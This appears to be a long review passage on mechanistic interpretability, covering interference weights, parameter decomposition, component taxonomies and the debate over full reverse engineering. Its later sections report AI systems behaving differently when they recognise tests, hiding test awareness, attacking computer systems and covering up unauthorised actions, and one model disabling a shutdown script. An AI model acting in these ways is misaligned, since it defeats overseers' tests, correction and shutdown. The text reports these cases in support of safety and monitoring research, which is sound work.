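Groups of neurons are a compromise between single neurons and learned directions. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva point out that SAEs often do poorly in tests of causal effect, and look for features made of several neurons instead of learning directions in the residual stream from scratch. One neuron can then take part in several features, but each feature is still tied to parts that exist in the model.

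The two sides may disagree partly because they expect different things of a unit. Using neurons as units introduces no approximation error, but a single neuron may have several modes. Learned features can separate those modes, but they replace the model with an approximation. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing any new dictionary method with MLP neurons, so that researchers can see how much learning a dictionary helps.

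### Connections that do nothing or do harm

If researchers had a perfect list of features, they could try to describe the whole model instead of tracing one prompt at a time. They would multiply weight matrices to get a *virtual weight* between every pair of features. But features connect through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. The model therefore can't set each virtual weight independently, and some will be large only as side effects of others. Researchers call a virtual weight an *interference weight* if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that their team studied individual prompts mainly to avoid such weights.

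In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. The model has 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. With a transcoder in place of the MLP layer, it has about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the logits promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. The model still favours "E" because the direct path, the attention heads and the MLP layer all give that token a fairly high score but make their mistakes on different tokens.

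The size of a virtual weight is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Turner and colleagues measured two other quantities. *Helpfulness* is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight, and it is negative for harmful weights. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

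Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its probability $p$. Suppose that on some input, one weight adds 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million. Its effectiveness on that input is about ½ × 9 × 0.000001 = 0.0000045. A weight that adds only 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105, over 20,000 times as much.

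The most effective virtual weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 and still left about 50 million virtual weights, about 17 times the number of parameters in the model.

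A better filter would probably not solve the problem. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights were helpful on average, though many only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but preserving 99% would require 13.6%. These estimates add up the effects of single weights, so they may not hold when researchers remove many at once. The team suspects that the problem is the basis, since a computation can be dense in one set of units and sparse in another. For example, the model may sort tokens into languages or parts of speech, and a simple rule for such a group becomes thousands of separate connections when written token by token.

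Interference also makes it harder to argue for neurons as the units to classify. The connection from "IN" to "utions" runs between a token and a logit, so neither polysemantic neurons nor a faulty dictionary can explain it. Neurons in different layers are connected through the crowded residual stream, so even if each neuron had a single clear function, the weights between them could still show apparent connections that the model never uses.

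### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights and doesn't assume that a head or a neuron is a natural part. Turner and colleagues describe an early version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, which splits all of a trained network's parameters into components of the same shape:

$$\theta = \sum_c P_c$$

The components have to add up to the original parameters, and as few as possible should be active on any one input. Each component should also be simple, meaning it involves few weight matrices and has low rank in each.

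The simplest possible component has rank one, so it reads a single direction and writes a single direction. Suppose a matrix does two jobs:

$$W x = u_1\left(v_1^{\top} x\right) + u_2\left(v_2^{\top} x\right)$$

If an input is orthogonal to $v_2$, the second term is zero and deleting it doesn't change the output. On another input, the first term might be zero instead. The matrix alone doesn't determine this split, because one can write it as a sum of rank-one terms in infinitely many ways. Requiring that few components be active on each input favours one split over the others.

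In principle, decomposing the weights into components can handle functions that don't match the divisions of the architecture. A head with two functions could contribute to two components, and a function spread over several heads could be a single component. Because the components add up to the original weights, they leave no unexplained remainder like an SAE's error term, but some of them may still not make sense to a person.

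A later version, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, learns rank-one pieces and ablates them at random to estimate how much each matters on a given input. It scales better and is more robust, and follow-up work has extended it to small transformers, including GPT-2. Another method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, looks for parts of the parameters that reconstruct how the loss on individual examples responds to changes in the weights.

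Researchers have applied these methods only to models much smaller than those studied with SAEs, which Anthropic researchers had already used on the production model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The methods also don't remove interference. Multiplying components from successive layers produces virtual weights too, and Turner and colleagues expect similar kinds of interference among them.

### Training models with few connections

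Researchers can train a network with fewer connections instead of trying to interpret a dense one after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then pruned the parts of the model that the task didn't need. The remaining circuits often contained neurons and residual-stream coordinates that corresponded to natural concepts, with a few easily interpreted connections between them.

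Single coordinates of the residual stream had meanings, although in an ordinary transformer they have no special status because one can rotate the stream freely. Rotating a matrix that is mostly zeros usually fills in the zeros, so requiring most weights to be zero gives the stream preferred axes, much as the nonlinear function does for neurons.

At a given model size, sparser weights make the circuits easier to interpret but the model less capable. Larger models have a better tradeoff between the two. Other researchers also use sparse connections in transcoders, by training each feature to depend on only a few earlier features.

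Drori repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment and found that some of the pruned circuits were small and easy to interpret but unfaithful to what the model computes. Drori therefore warns against judging the method only by how small a circuit can be at a given loss. The circuits of a weight-sparse model also explain an ordinary language model only to the extent that both models learn the same algorithms.

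## Whether a principled taxonomy of components exists

In a good taxonomy, a label carries more information than the observation that led someone to apply it. A chemist who learns that an element is a noble gas can predict that it will hardly react, even with substances nobody has tried. A classification of components would be similarly useful if it met four criteria:

1. Coverage: its classes take in most of a model's components.
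2. Independence: the definition of a class doesn't refer to one particular task.
3. Recurrence: the same classes appear in models with different random starting weights, sizes and architectures.
4. Prediction: knowing a component's class helps to predict what it will do on new inputs.

No existing classification meets all four criteria. The class of S-inhibition heads fails the independence criterion because its definition depends on a single sentence-completion task. Sorting neurons by the angle between the directions they read and write covers every neuron and requires no task, but it does not show what a neuron responds to.

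A class also has to be more than an artifact of the method that found it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Analyses that were standard at the time found spots in its brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analyses hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons, so some spots passed the test by chance.

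Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. For a class of components, one obvious alternative is that components of an untrained network fit the class equally well.

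### How induction heads measure up

Induction heads pass that last test, since the transformers that Gonon and colleagues trained scored at chance until the heads formed.

Induction heads also do well on independence, because their behavioural definition uses random tokens, which belong to no natural task. Researchers still have to choose the cut-off, however.

Induction heads meet the recurrence criterion better than they meet the others. Olsson and colleagues saw them form in models of many sizes, and Aoyama and colleagues could predict when they would form. One-layer models don't have them, but the theory explains why.

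A single class can't provide coverage by itself, and estimates for all the named classes together depend heavily on how researchers count.

The class does worst on prediction. Joshi and colleagues argue that a question such as "What does this head do?" has no definite answer until somebody specifies an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer it. They sort such quantities with a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests:

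- Association: do certain activations occur together with refusals?
- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
- Counterfactual: would the model have refused one particular harmful request, which it in fact answered, if the activations had been different?

Evidence for one kind of claim about a component doesn't justify another kind. A head's prefix-matching score measures an association that helps predict where the head will attend in other repeated sequences. It doesn't show whether removing the head would impair copying. Testing that requires an intervention such as ablation, and ablations have given mixed results, even on copying tasks.

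The label "induction head" is even less informative about what a head does on ordinary text. For example, nobody could have predicted from the label what induction heads contribute to the indirect object identification circuit.

### What recurs from model to model

Elhage and colleagues began with attention-only models of at most two layers because they hoped to find simple patterns that would also apply to larger models. That plan depends on universality, which the evidence so far supports better for algorithms and types of component than for individual components.

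*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Different attention heads could take over a function during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same. The algorithms and the types of component tended to replicate across model sizes. Circuit size grew with model size and could fluctuate considerably during training even when the algorithm didn't change.

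These results favour a taxonomy of roles over a list of particular heads, as do the takeovers that Yao and colleagues later saw in agreement circuits. However, the models in the 2024 study all came from the Pythia family and were trained on the same data in the same order, so some of the similarity across sizes may come from the data.

Successor heads are better evidence that a class can recur across families. Gould and colleagues found them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, and different organisations trained these families on different data. Searching for a known type can show that it is widespread, but not how much of each model consists of types unique to that model.

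Small networks make that easier to study. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks on group composition. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. For example, rearranging five objects in one way and then in another is equivalent to a single rearrangement. The network receives two elements, $a$ and $b$, and has to output their combination, $c = ab$.

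The researchers proposed an algorithm that uses *representations* in the mathematical sense. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each element so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. The network can then score each possible answer by

$$\text{logit}(c) = \text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \text{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when $abc^{-1}$ is the identity, which is the case when $c = ab$. Mathematicians know every basic representation of such a group. The 120 rearrangements of five objects have seven, including a trivial one that carries no information.

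The researchers found this algorithm in all their networks, but the networks differed in which representations they used and the order in which they learned them. For this task there is something like the "periodic table" that Olah and colleagues imagined, but a researcher can't use it to predict which entries a particular network contains. The algorithm itself is also in dispute, since Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), explained networks trained on the same kind of task through subgroups instead.

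At the level of single neurons, universality is much rarer. Gurnee and colleagues found counterparts in other GPT-2 models for only 1–5% of neurons.

Comparisons of whole layers are more encouraging. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review evidence that networks with different starting weights, widths and architectures learn similar representations (patterns of activation). Similarities also appear between networks trained on different sets of photographs, and even between vision and language models. They grow as models become larger and perform better.

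Similar layers need not contain similar components, however. Let each row of a matrix $X$ hold a layer's activations on one input. Some common measures compare only $XX^{\top}$, which records how alike the layer's responses are for every pair of inputs. If $R$ is a rotation, then

$$(XR)(XR)^{\top} = X R R^{\top} X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$$

Two layers can therefore get a perfect similarity score without sharing any neurons. Simon and colleagues add that the apparent convergence depends crucially on which measure is used, and that nobody fully knows how far it extends.

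One hypothesis is that universal structure in the data ultimately explains why different models' representations converge. Induction heads fit this idea, since they form only when word pairs recur often and reliably enough in the training data. If the hypothesis is right, a taxonomy drawn up for models of human language might not apply to models trained on other kinds of data.

### Real joints that better tools will find

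Researchers disagree about what these results mean for classification. Many expect a trained network to have one natural division into parts, even if no one has found it yet. They speak of carving networks at their joints, an image from Plato. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that Bereska and Gavves describe much of the field's work as a search for "the true, disentangled features".

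Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend this view on philosophical grounds in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that a network that has learned to generalise already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, the *ur-explanation*, which consists of the computations the network performs on its learned representations. A researcher's explanation is *explanatorily faithful* if the intermediate values it predicts closely match the network's activations at every layer. This is stricter than the usual standard of faithfulness, which compares only outputs.

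Their case for realism adapts the "no miracles" argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made about science. Putnam reasoned that scientific theories predict new observations so well that it would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice:

1. Neural networks make accurate predictions about data they have never seen. This would be a miracle if their internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world.
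2. Suppose a researcher's explanation accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that these activations work as representations. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation didn't roughly match the ur-explanation.

They conclude that features are real and that the ur-explanation is unique. The argument supports the first conclusion better than the second. If two different explanations both predict the activations, their success doesn't show which is right. In the tiny XOR network, Méloux, Portet and colleagues found perfect matches for two different ways of building the function from simpler gates.

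The second step also applies to few published circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest using Shi and colleagues' statistical tests to judge whether an explanation is good enough, but add that the significance levels used in practice may be far too weak. The indirect object circuit failed all three strict tests.

Even if networks have natural components, those components might be of little use to people. Mechanistic interpretability also depends on the assumption that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and present it as a conjecture.

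If networks divide naturally into components, methods that start from different assumptions should give increasingly similar answers as they improve. Larger dictionaries of learned features should converge on a particular set instead of splitting features indefinitely. Persistent disagreement between equally faithful methods would be evidence against this view. At present, its supporters can blame any disagreement on poor tools, so the view will be hard to test until they specify how good the tools must be for disagreement to count against it.

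### Joints that cross the architecture

Other researchers also look for real units but don't expect them to match heads, neurons or single weights. Engineers chose those parts before training, and training doesn't necessarily give each one a single function.

A toy model described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in January 2024 shows how a mismatch between heads and functions could arise. The researchers generated training data with five attention heads, each with its own attention patterns and fixed OV weights, then trained a model that had to combine the five patterns into only two heads. Anyone who classified those two heads would be classifying mixtures of independent functions.

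If this position is correct, units found by decomposing the weights, or by combining pieces of several heads, will have simpler descriptions than the architectural parts and will allow better predictions of the effects of edits. The results on heads with several functions, such as the line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, favour this position.

The position would be much less appealing if the architectural parts worked just as well. Tigges and colleagues describe three ways neurons could have been unsuitable units. Neurons might rarely have had identifiable roles in a computation, they might have responded strongly to inputs that no short description covers, or it might have been hard to describe them precisely enough to predict when they fire. They report that these problems mostly did not occur. Cammarata likewise holds that a network's own mechanisms are its understandable building blocks.

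Attention heads might not be good units even if neurons are. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons but only 144 heads, so the functions that need attention have to share far fewer components. A taxonomy might therefore use neurons for the MLP layers and some other division for attention.

Researchers can also try to create clear boundaries between components during training, as Gao and colleagues did with their weight-sparse transformers. But they have found it hard to keep these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Success with such models would show that component boundaries can follow the architecture, but not that they do so in ordinarily trained models.

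### Functions relative to a purpose

Williams and colleagues question the assumption that there is a single correct decomposition, which they call the "One True Decomposition". They draw on the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. On this account, a researcher first has to specify the phenomenon to be explained, which helps determine what belongs to the mechanism.

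Biologists work at many levels, from ecosystems down to molecules. One neuroscientist may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step, while another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both describe mechanisms, and neither level is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues think the same is true of neural networks. In their view, feature splitting seems like a defect only if you assume that one list of features must be the right one.

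They recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding often requires several models suited to different aims. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Someone who wants to control a model's outputs may therefore need different units from someone trying to detect deception.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept much of this, although they believe in a unique ur-explanation. They write that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and what they want to do with it. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about its safety requires far more precision. Researchers also adopt assumptions when they choose a tool. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once.

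The two parts of their view are compatible if the ur-explanation is like a landscape and researchers' explanations are like maps of it. A road map and a geological map can both be accurate and still divide the same land differently. But a taxonomy of components would then belong to a particular kind of explanation rather than to the ur-explanation itself.

Names such as "name mover" and "S-inhibition head" describe what a component is for, but not how it works. Similarly, "the heart exists to pump blood" states the heart's purpose without explaining how it pumps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude such explanations from mechanistic interpretability, which they define as the search for causal mechanisms. The names therefore become mechanistic explanations only when researchers can back them with an account of how the heads work.

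Williams and colleagues also distinguish between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the part of the model that carries the information, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is what the information is about, such as Texas or whether a noun is singular or plural. Researchers use "feature" for both, but classifying vehicles would produce a different taxonomy from classifying contents. For example, two models could represent the same facts about Texas, one with a single neuron and the other with a direction spread over hundreds of neurons.

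Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three requirements for representational content from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. The third requirement is met when intervening on the activations can make the model treat an input as having a property it lacks.

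The direction for grammatical number that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in Gemma 2B meets all three requirements. A label such as "number direction" can therefore be well supported even if the direction isn't part of a unique decomposition of the model.

If pluralism is right, no decomposition will be best for every purpose. Scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark give some support for this, because the circuits that most strongly promoted the right answers were among the worst at reproducing the model's behaviour. A decomposition that outperformed all others at prediction, control and the detection of deception in many models would be strong evidence against pluralism.

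Under pluralism, some classifications are still better than others, because once a researcher has chosen a question and a quantity to estimate, an experiment can show that the answer is wrong. But a label that is justified for one purpose may fail for another, so a pluralist taxonomy would have to state the purpose of each of its classes.

### Circuits as what training selects together

The other positions mostly classify the parts of a finished model. In the LessWrong essay *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) looks for the boundaries of circuits in the training process. The essay treats circuits as units of selection, by analogy with evolution. Training keeps a circuit that reduces the loss and weakens one that doesn't, so the parts of a circuit should "live together, die together". To find circuits, a researcher would look for parts that training selects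 as a group.

CarolusRenniusVitellius no longer thinks the analogy solves the problem. Its predictions depend heavily on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment, and the obvious answers don't seem consistent with one another. The essay therefore treats where one circuit ends and another begins as the central problem and presents its proposal as incomplete.

A result in the theory of training shows one way in which parts can become tied together. Take the smallest possible two-layer network, whose output is $w_2 w_1 x$. When training proceeds in very small steps, each weight changes in proportion to the other, with the same factor $g$:

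$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = g\,w_2, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = g\,w_1$$

It follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(w_1^2 - w_2^2\right) = 2g\,w_1 w_2 - 2g\,w_1 w_2 = 0$$

The difference $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ never changes. If $w_1$ starts at 1 and $w_2$ at 0, then by the time $w_2$ reaches 3, $w_1$ must have grown to $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, so neither can become large alone. According to Simon and colleagues, similar laws hold for the layers of larger linear networks and for the query and key matrices of attention, though ordinary training slightly breaks them because its steps are larger and noisier. This is a reason to treat the query and key matrices of one head as a unit, but it doesn't show which heads belong to the same circuit.

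In the simplified model of Muşat and colleagues, the parts of the induction circuit formed one after another, and the earlier parts created the pressure to learn the later ones. A definition based on selection would have to include this kind of dependence, so "together" can't simply mean "at the same time".

The agreement circuit in pythia-1b is a harder case. Most of the neurons that respond to plural subjects remained in place, but a different head took over carrying their signal. If the parts of a circuit have to disappear together, the neurons and the first head were never one circuit, even though they produced the right verb together early in training. Alternatively, a circuit might survive the replacement of a part, as an animal survives the replacement of its cells. The definition would then need a rule for when a circuit with a replaced part is still the same circuit.

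The proposal predicts that parts with a shared training history will also depend on one another in the finished model. Researchers would have evidence against it if they often found parts that had grown and faded together but could be removed separately without affecting each other's function. Correlated histories alone are weak evidence that parts belong together, because two unrelated circuits may form at the same time when both depend on the same kind of text. A better test would be to disable one part during training and continue the run. If the parts belong together, the others should weaken or take on new functions, while unrelated circuits that formed at the same time should develop as before.

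## Whether full reverse engineering should remain the goal

A taxonomy of every component would matter most to researchers who want to describe a whole network. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer had that aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained why the team had turned to narrower problems with measurable benefits. Four days later Leo Gao, first author of the OpenAI study of weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal in a personal reply. Anthropic's team described a change in its own priorities a year later.

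### DeepMind's reasons for turning away

The DeepMind team wants the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) to go well. It also wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and preferably sooner, since it thinks AGI could arrive in two to five years. Its projects now usually aim at an intermediate goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. The team then looks for a proxy task to measure progress towards that goal on a current model.

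Their main example comes from Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for test recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better. The researchers understood very little of the model's internals, but they could repair a test that had stopped working.

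The DeepMind team worked on SAEs for much of 2024, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Nanda and colleagues now consider this a mistake, because they couldn't tell from a lower error what an SAE was good for. They learned more by testing SAEs on tasks. For example, contrary to their expectations, classifiers built on SAE features generally didn't handle unfamiliar data better. SAEs remained useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or place.

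The team also doubts that near-complete reverse engineering is within reach. Larger SAEs find concepts in the error smaller ones leave, so interference between features can't explain all of that error. When researchers ablate one component, others compensate, which makes the results of causal experiments harder to interpret. Current models write long chains of reasoning, hold conversations and use software tools. A circuit usually describes a single pass through the network, while a 10,000-token answer takes about 10,000 passes, each of which can depend on the ones before.

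Most of the named attention heads came from research on toy models and small language models such as GPT-2 small. Nanda and colleagues don't regard these models as good places for open-ended exploration, because a researcher may study quirks that no frontier model shares. They think good projects on such models are possible, but expect stronger justification for them.

### Gao's case for full understanding

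Gao first argues that researchers can use a mechanistic account to decide between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour. A model that behaves well might share its developers' goals, or it might be scheming, meaning that it hides different goals until it can act on them. Gao compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the results may still be misleading, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

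The Sonnet 4.5 experiment shows where this could help. Subtracting the direction may have exposed misaligned behaviour that the model would otherwise have suppressed. But the direction might also have contained something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it caused the behaviour. Nanda and colleagues mention this possibility and don't think it applies here. Knowing what the direction does inside the model would give a firmer answer than their judgement.

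Gao's second argument is that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail. This matters because AGI will probably differ a good deal from current models, so a method that works today may stop working without warning.

Gao thinks researchers can measure progress without an exact definition of full understanding. They can test descriptions of features with simulated activations, as Tigges and colleagues later did for neurons, and test circuits with causal scrubbing or something stricter. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests Gao knows of, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and make them stricter over time. Because stricter tests make results look less impressive, Gao wants the field to reward rigour enough to compensate.

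As evidence of progress, Gao compares the indirect object circuit with circuits from weight-sparse transformers. The indirect object circuit uses 1,664 attention channels, counting 64 for each head, while the sparse circuits need about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The sparse circuits also passed a somewhat harder test, in which the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole training distribution instead of over task sentences. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the researchers had trained the sparse models to be interpretable.

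A commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. Researchers could settle for explanations that are much more reliable than testing the model from the outside, but the commenter saw little reason to call that goal ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but argues that the potential benefits justify the attempt.

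### Whether researchers can plan for a payoff

Other critics object to choosing research by its expected use. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), a workshop response to the post, compares the field's situation to a period of upheaval among glassmakers in seventeenth-century Venice.

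Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected work sometimes leads to important discoveries, but they disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. They think too many researchers will choose it because most of them enjoy it. Their compromise is to let people explore freely for a fixed time, often two weeks, and then ask for a task on which the new insight makes a difference, which can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention.

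The examples of Newton and Darwin are weak evidence, because they leave out the curious researchers who discovered nothing. But two weeks is very short for the kind of work in dispute. A rule that drops projects without early results will tend to favour simple methods, even if slower ones would eventually have done better.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team originally aimed to fully understand neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact to support behaviour. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

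Lindsey starts with what safety work needs now. Companies can catch some problems by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, but this gets harder as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants monitors that read a model's activations directly.

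The team also investigates incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Explaining such an incident often requires evidence about what was happening inside the model when it acted. The team also aims to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

These reasons would apply even if full reverse engineering were going well, but the DeepMind team also cites disappointing results from ambitious work, including its own. Demand from outside the interpretability teams also supports a shift away from full reverse engineering. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Goodfire as one of four organisations that will independently evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of its models.

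Anthropic's team is continuing some basic science on model cognition and generalisation, and it now studies cognition at several levels of abstraction. For example, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. They found a privileged set of representations that the model can report, modulate and use in flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Researchers can test such a claim by changing the representations, without first listing the heads and neurons that produce them.

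### Is partial understanding useful?

There is now fairly strong evidence that partial understanding can be useful, some of it from work close to circuit analysis. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues report an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

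They traced the drop to attention, where harm features on the key side interacted with a refusal feature on the query side and lowered the correct answer's attention scores. Suppressing that one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss. The researchers present this as preliminary, and it concerns one narrow behaviour. Still, they were able to find where to intervene after explaining very little of the model.

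Other useful methods don't identify components. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model, one to describe an activation in text and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation, but it doesn't explicitly reward truthfulness. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output.

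*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that when a model writes a description of an activation, nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the description, and the model may make things up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods. That is a reasonable answer when people have time to investigate a finding, but a weaker one when a monitor has to judge thousands of conversations by itself.

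The post also argues that judging interpretability by task scores favors whatever beats simpler methods, rather than what produces understanding. Sometimes the simpler methods are enough. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, Nanda and colleagues read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. This investigation needed no access to the model's internals, but it depended on the written reasoning reflecting what the model was doing. Lindsey worries that researchers will be able to rely on written reasoning less and less.

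### Does circuit work scale to frontier models?

Researchers can already run circuit methods on large models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, but covering all of a model's behaviour is difficult. Each traced circuit explains one behaviour, often on a few prompts, and inneratom-ai found that the number of neurons needed per token grew with model size.

Gao doesn't expect weight-sparse training itself to scale to frontier models. The plan is to understand small models thoroughly, find motifs that recur in them, and use these to make the methods more efficient for the next size up. An interpretable model the size of GPT-1 would help researchers build one the size of GPT-2. Gao also suggests tying a sparse model's representations to those of an existing model, so that researchers can use the sparse model to explain the existing one on a narrow range of inputs.

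Induction heads give this plan some support, since researchers found them in small models first and later in large ones. However, few-shot learning in the larger models depends more on function-vector heads. Studying small models can help researchers decide what to look for in a large one, but so far it hasn't shown how much they will miss. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that training models to be interpretable will become efficient enough for frontier models. The evidence from present methods supports their view, though it can't show what better methods would achieve.

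### Can AI agents do the describing?

A person can't describe millions of components by hand, so full reverse engineering looks more practical if AI agents can do the work. Nanda and colleagues count automated investigations among the field's successes. Goodfire's agents have written descriptions of individual neurons, and Cammarata sees experiments on this scale as one reason for optimism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents written descriptions of activations and had them investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the descriptions, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

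Describing parts is easier than explaining how they combine. A team of agents could describe every neuron in GPT-2 small, but the model has about 680 million pairs of neurons. Most pairs probably don't matter, but someone has to find out which ones do, and many behaviours involve more than two neurons.

Using agents also doesn't settle what the components are. Agents can describe neurons, SAE features or pieces of the weights equally readily, and CarolusRenniusVitellius argues that the field still lacks a clear ontology of computation in networks. People may also not come to understand the model, because if agents write the descriptions and other agents consult them, no human needs to understand much. The descriptions could be useful for monitoring or control and still fall short of what Gao hopes for, and people would have to trust the agents that wrote them.

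### A judgement about priorities

DeepMind's team makes a claim about where an additional researcher can do most good. It calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and says it can't rule out success with more time and investment. Nanda has gone further, according to Robert Wiblin, who reports in his introduction to an interview that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the programme is probably dead. Nanda knows the work well, but this is still a forecast.

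Showing that full reverse engineering is impossible would need a different kind of argument. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford University, describes two such arguments that sceptics make. The first is that performance and interpretability inherently conflict, so the best models will always be opaque. The second is that faithful explanations grow more complex as systems do, until they are too complicated to be useful. The evidence on the first is mixed, since the weight-sparse transformers fit it but Cammarata's retrained image network doesn't.

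Neither argument would rule out a taxonomy, because components can fall into useful classes even if nobody explains the whole network. Nanda and colleagues suspect that models combine some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, with a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. If they are right, a taxonomy might describe the legible part well but leave many components unclassified.

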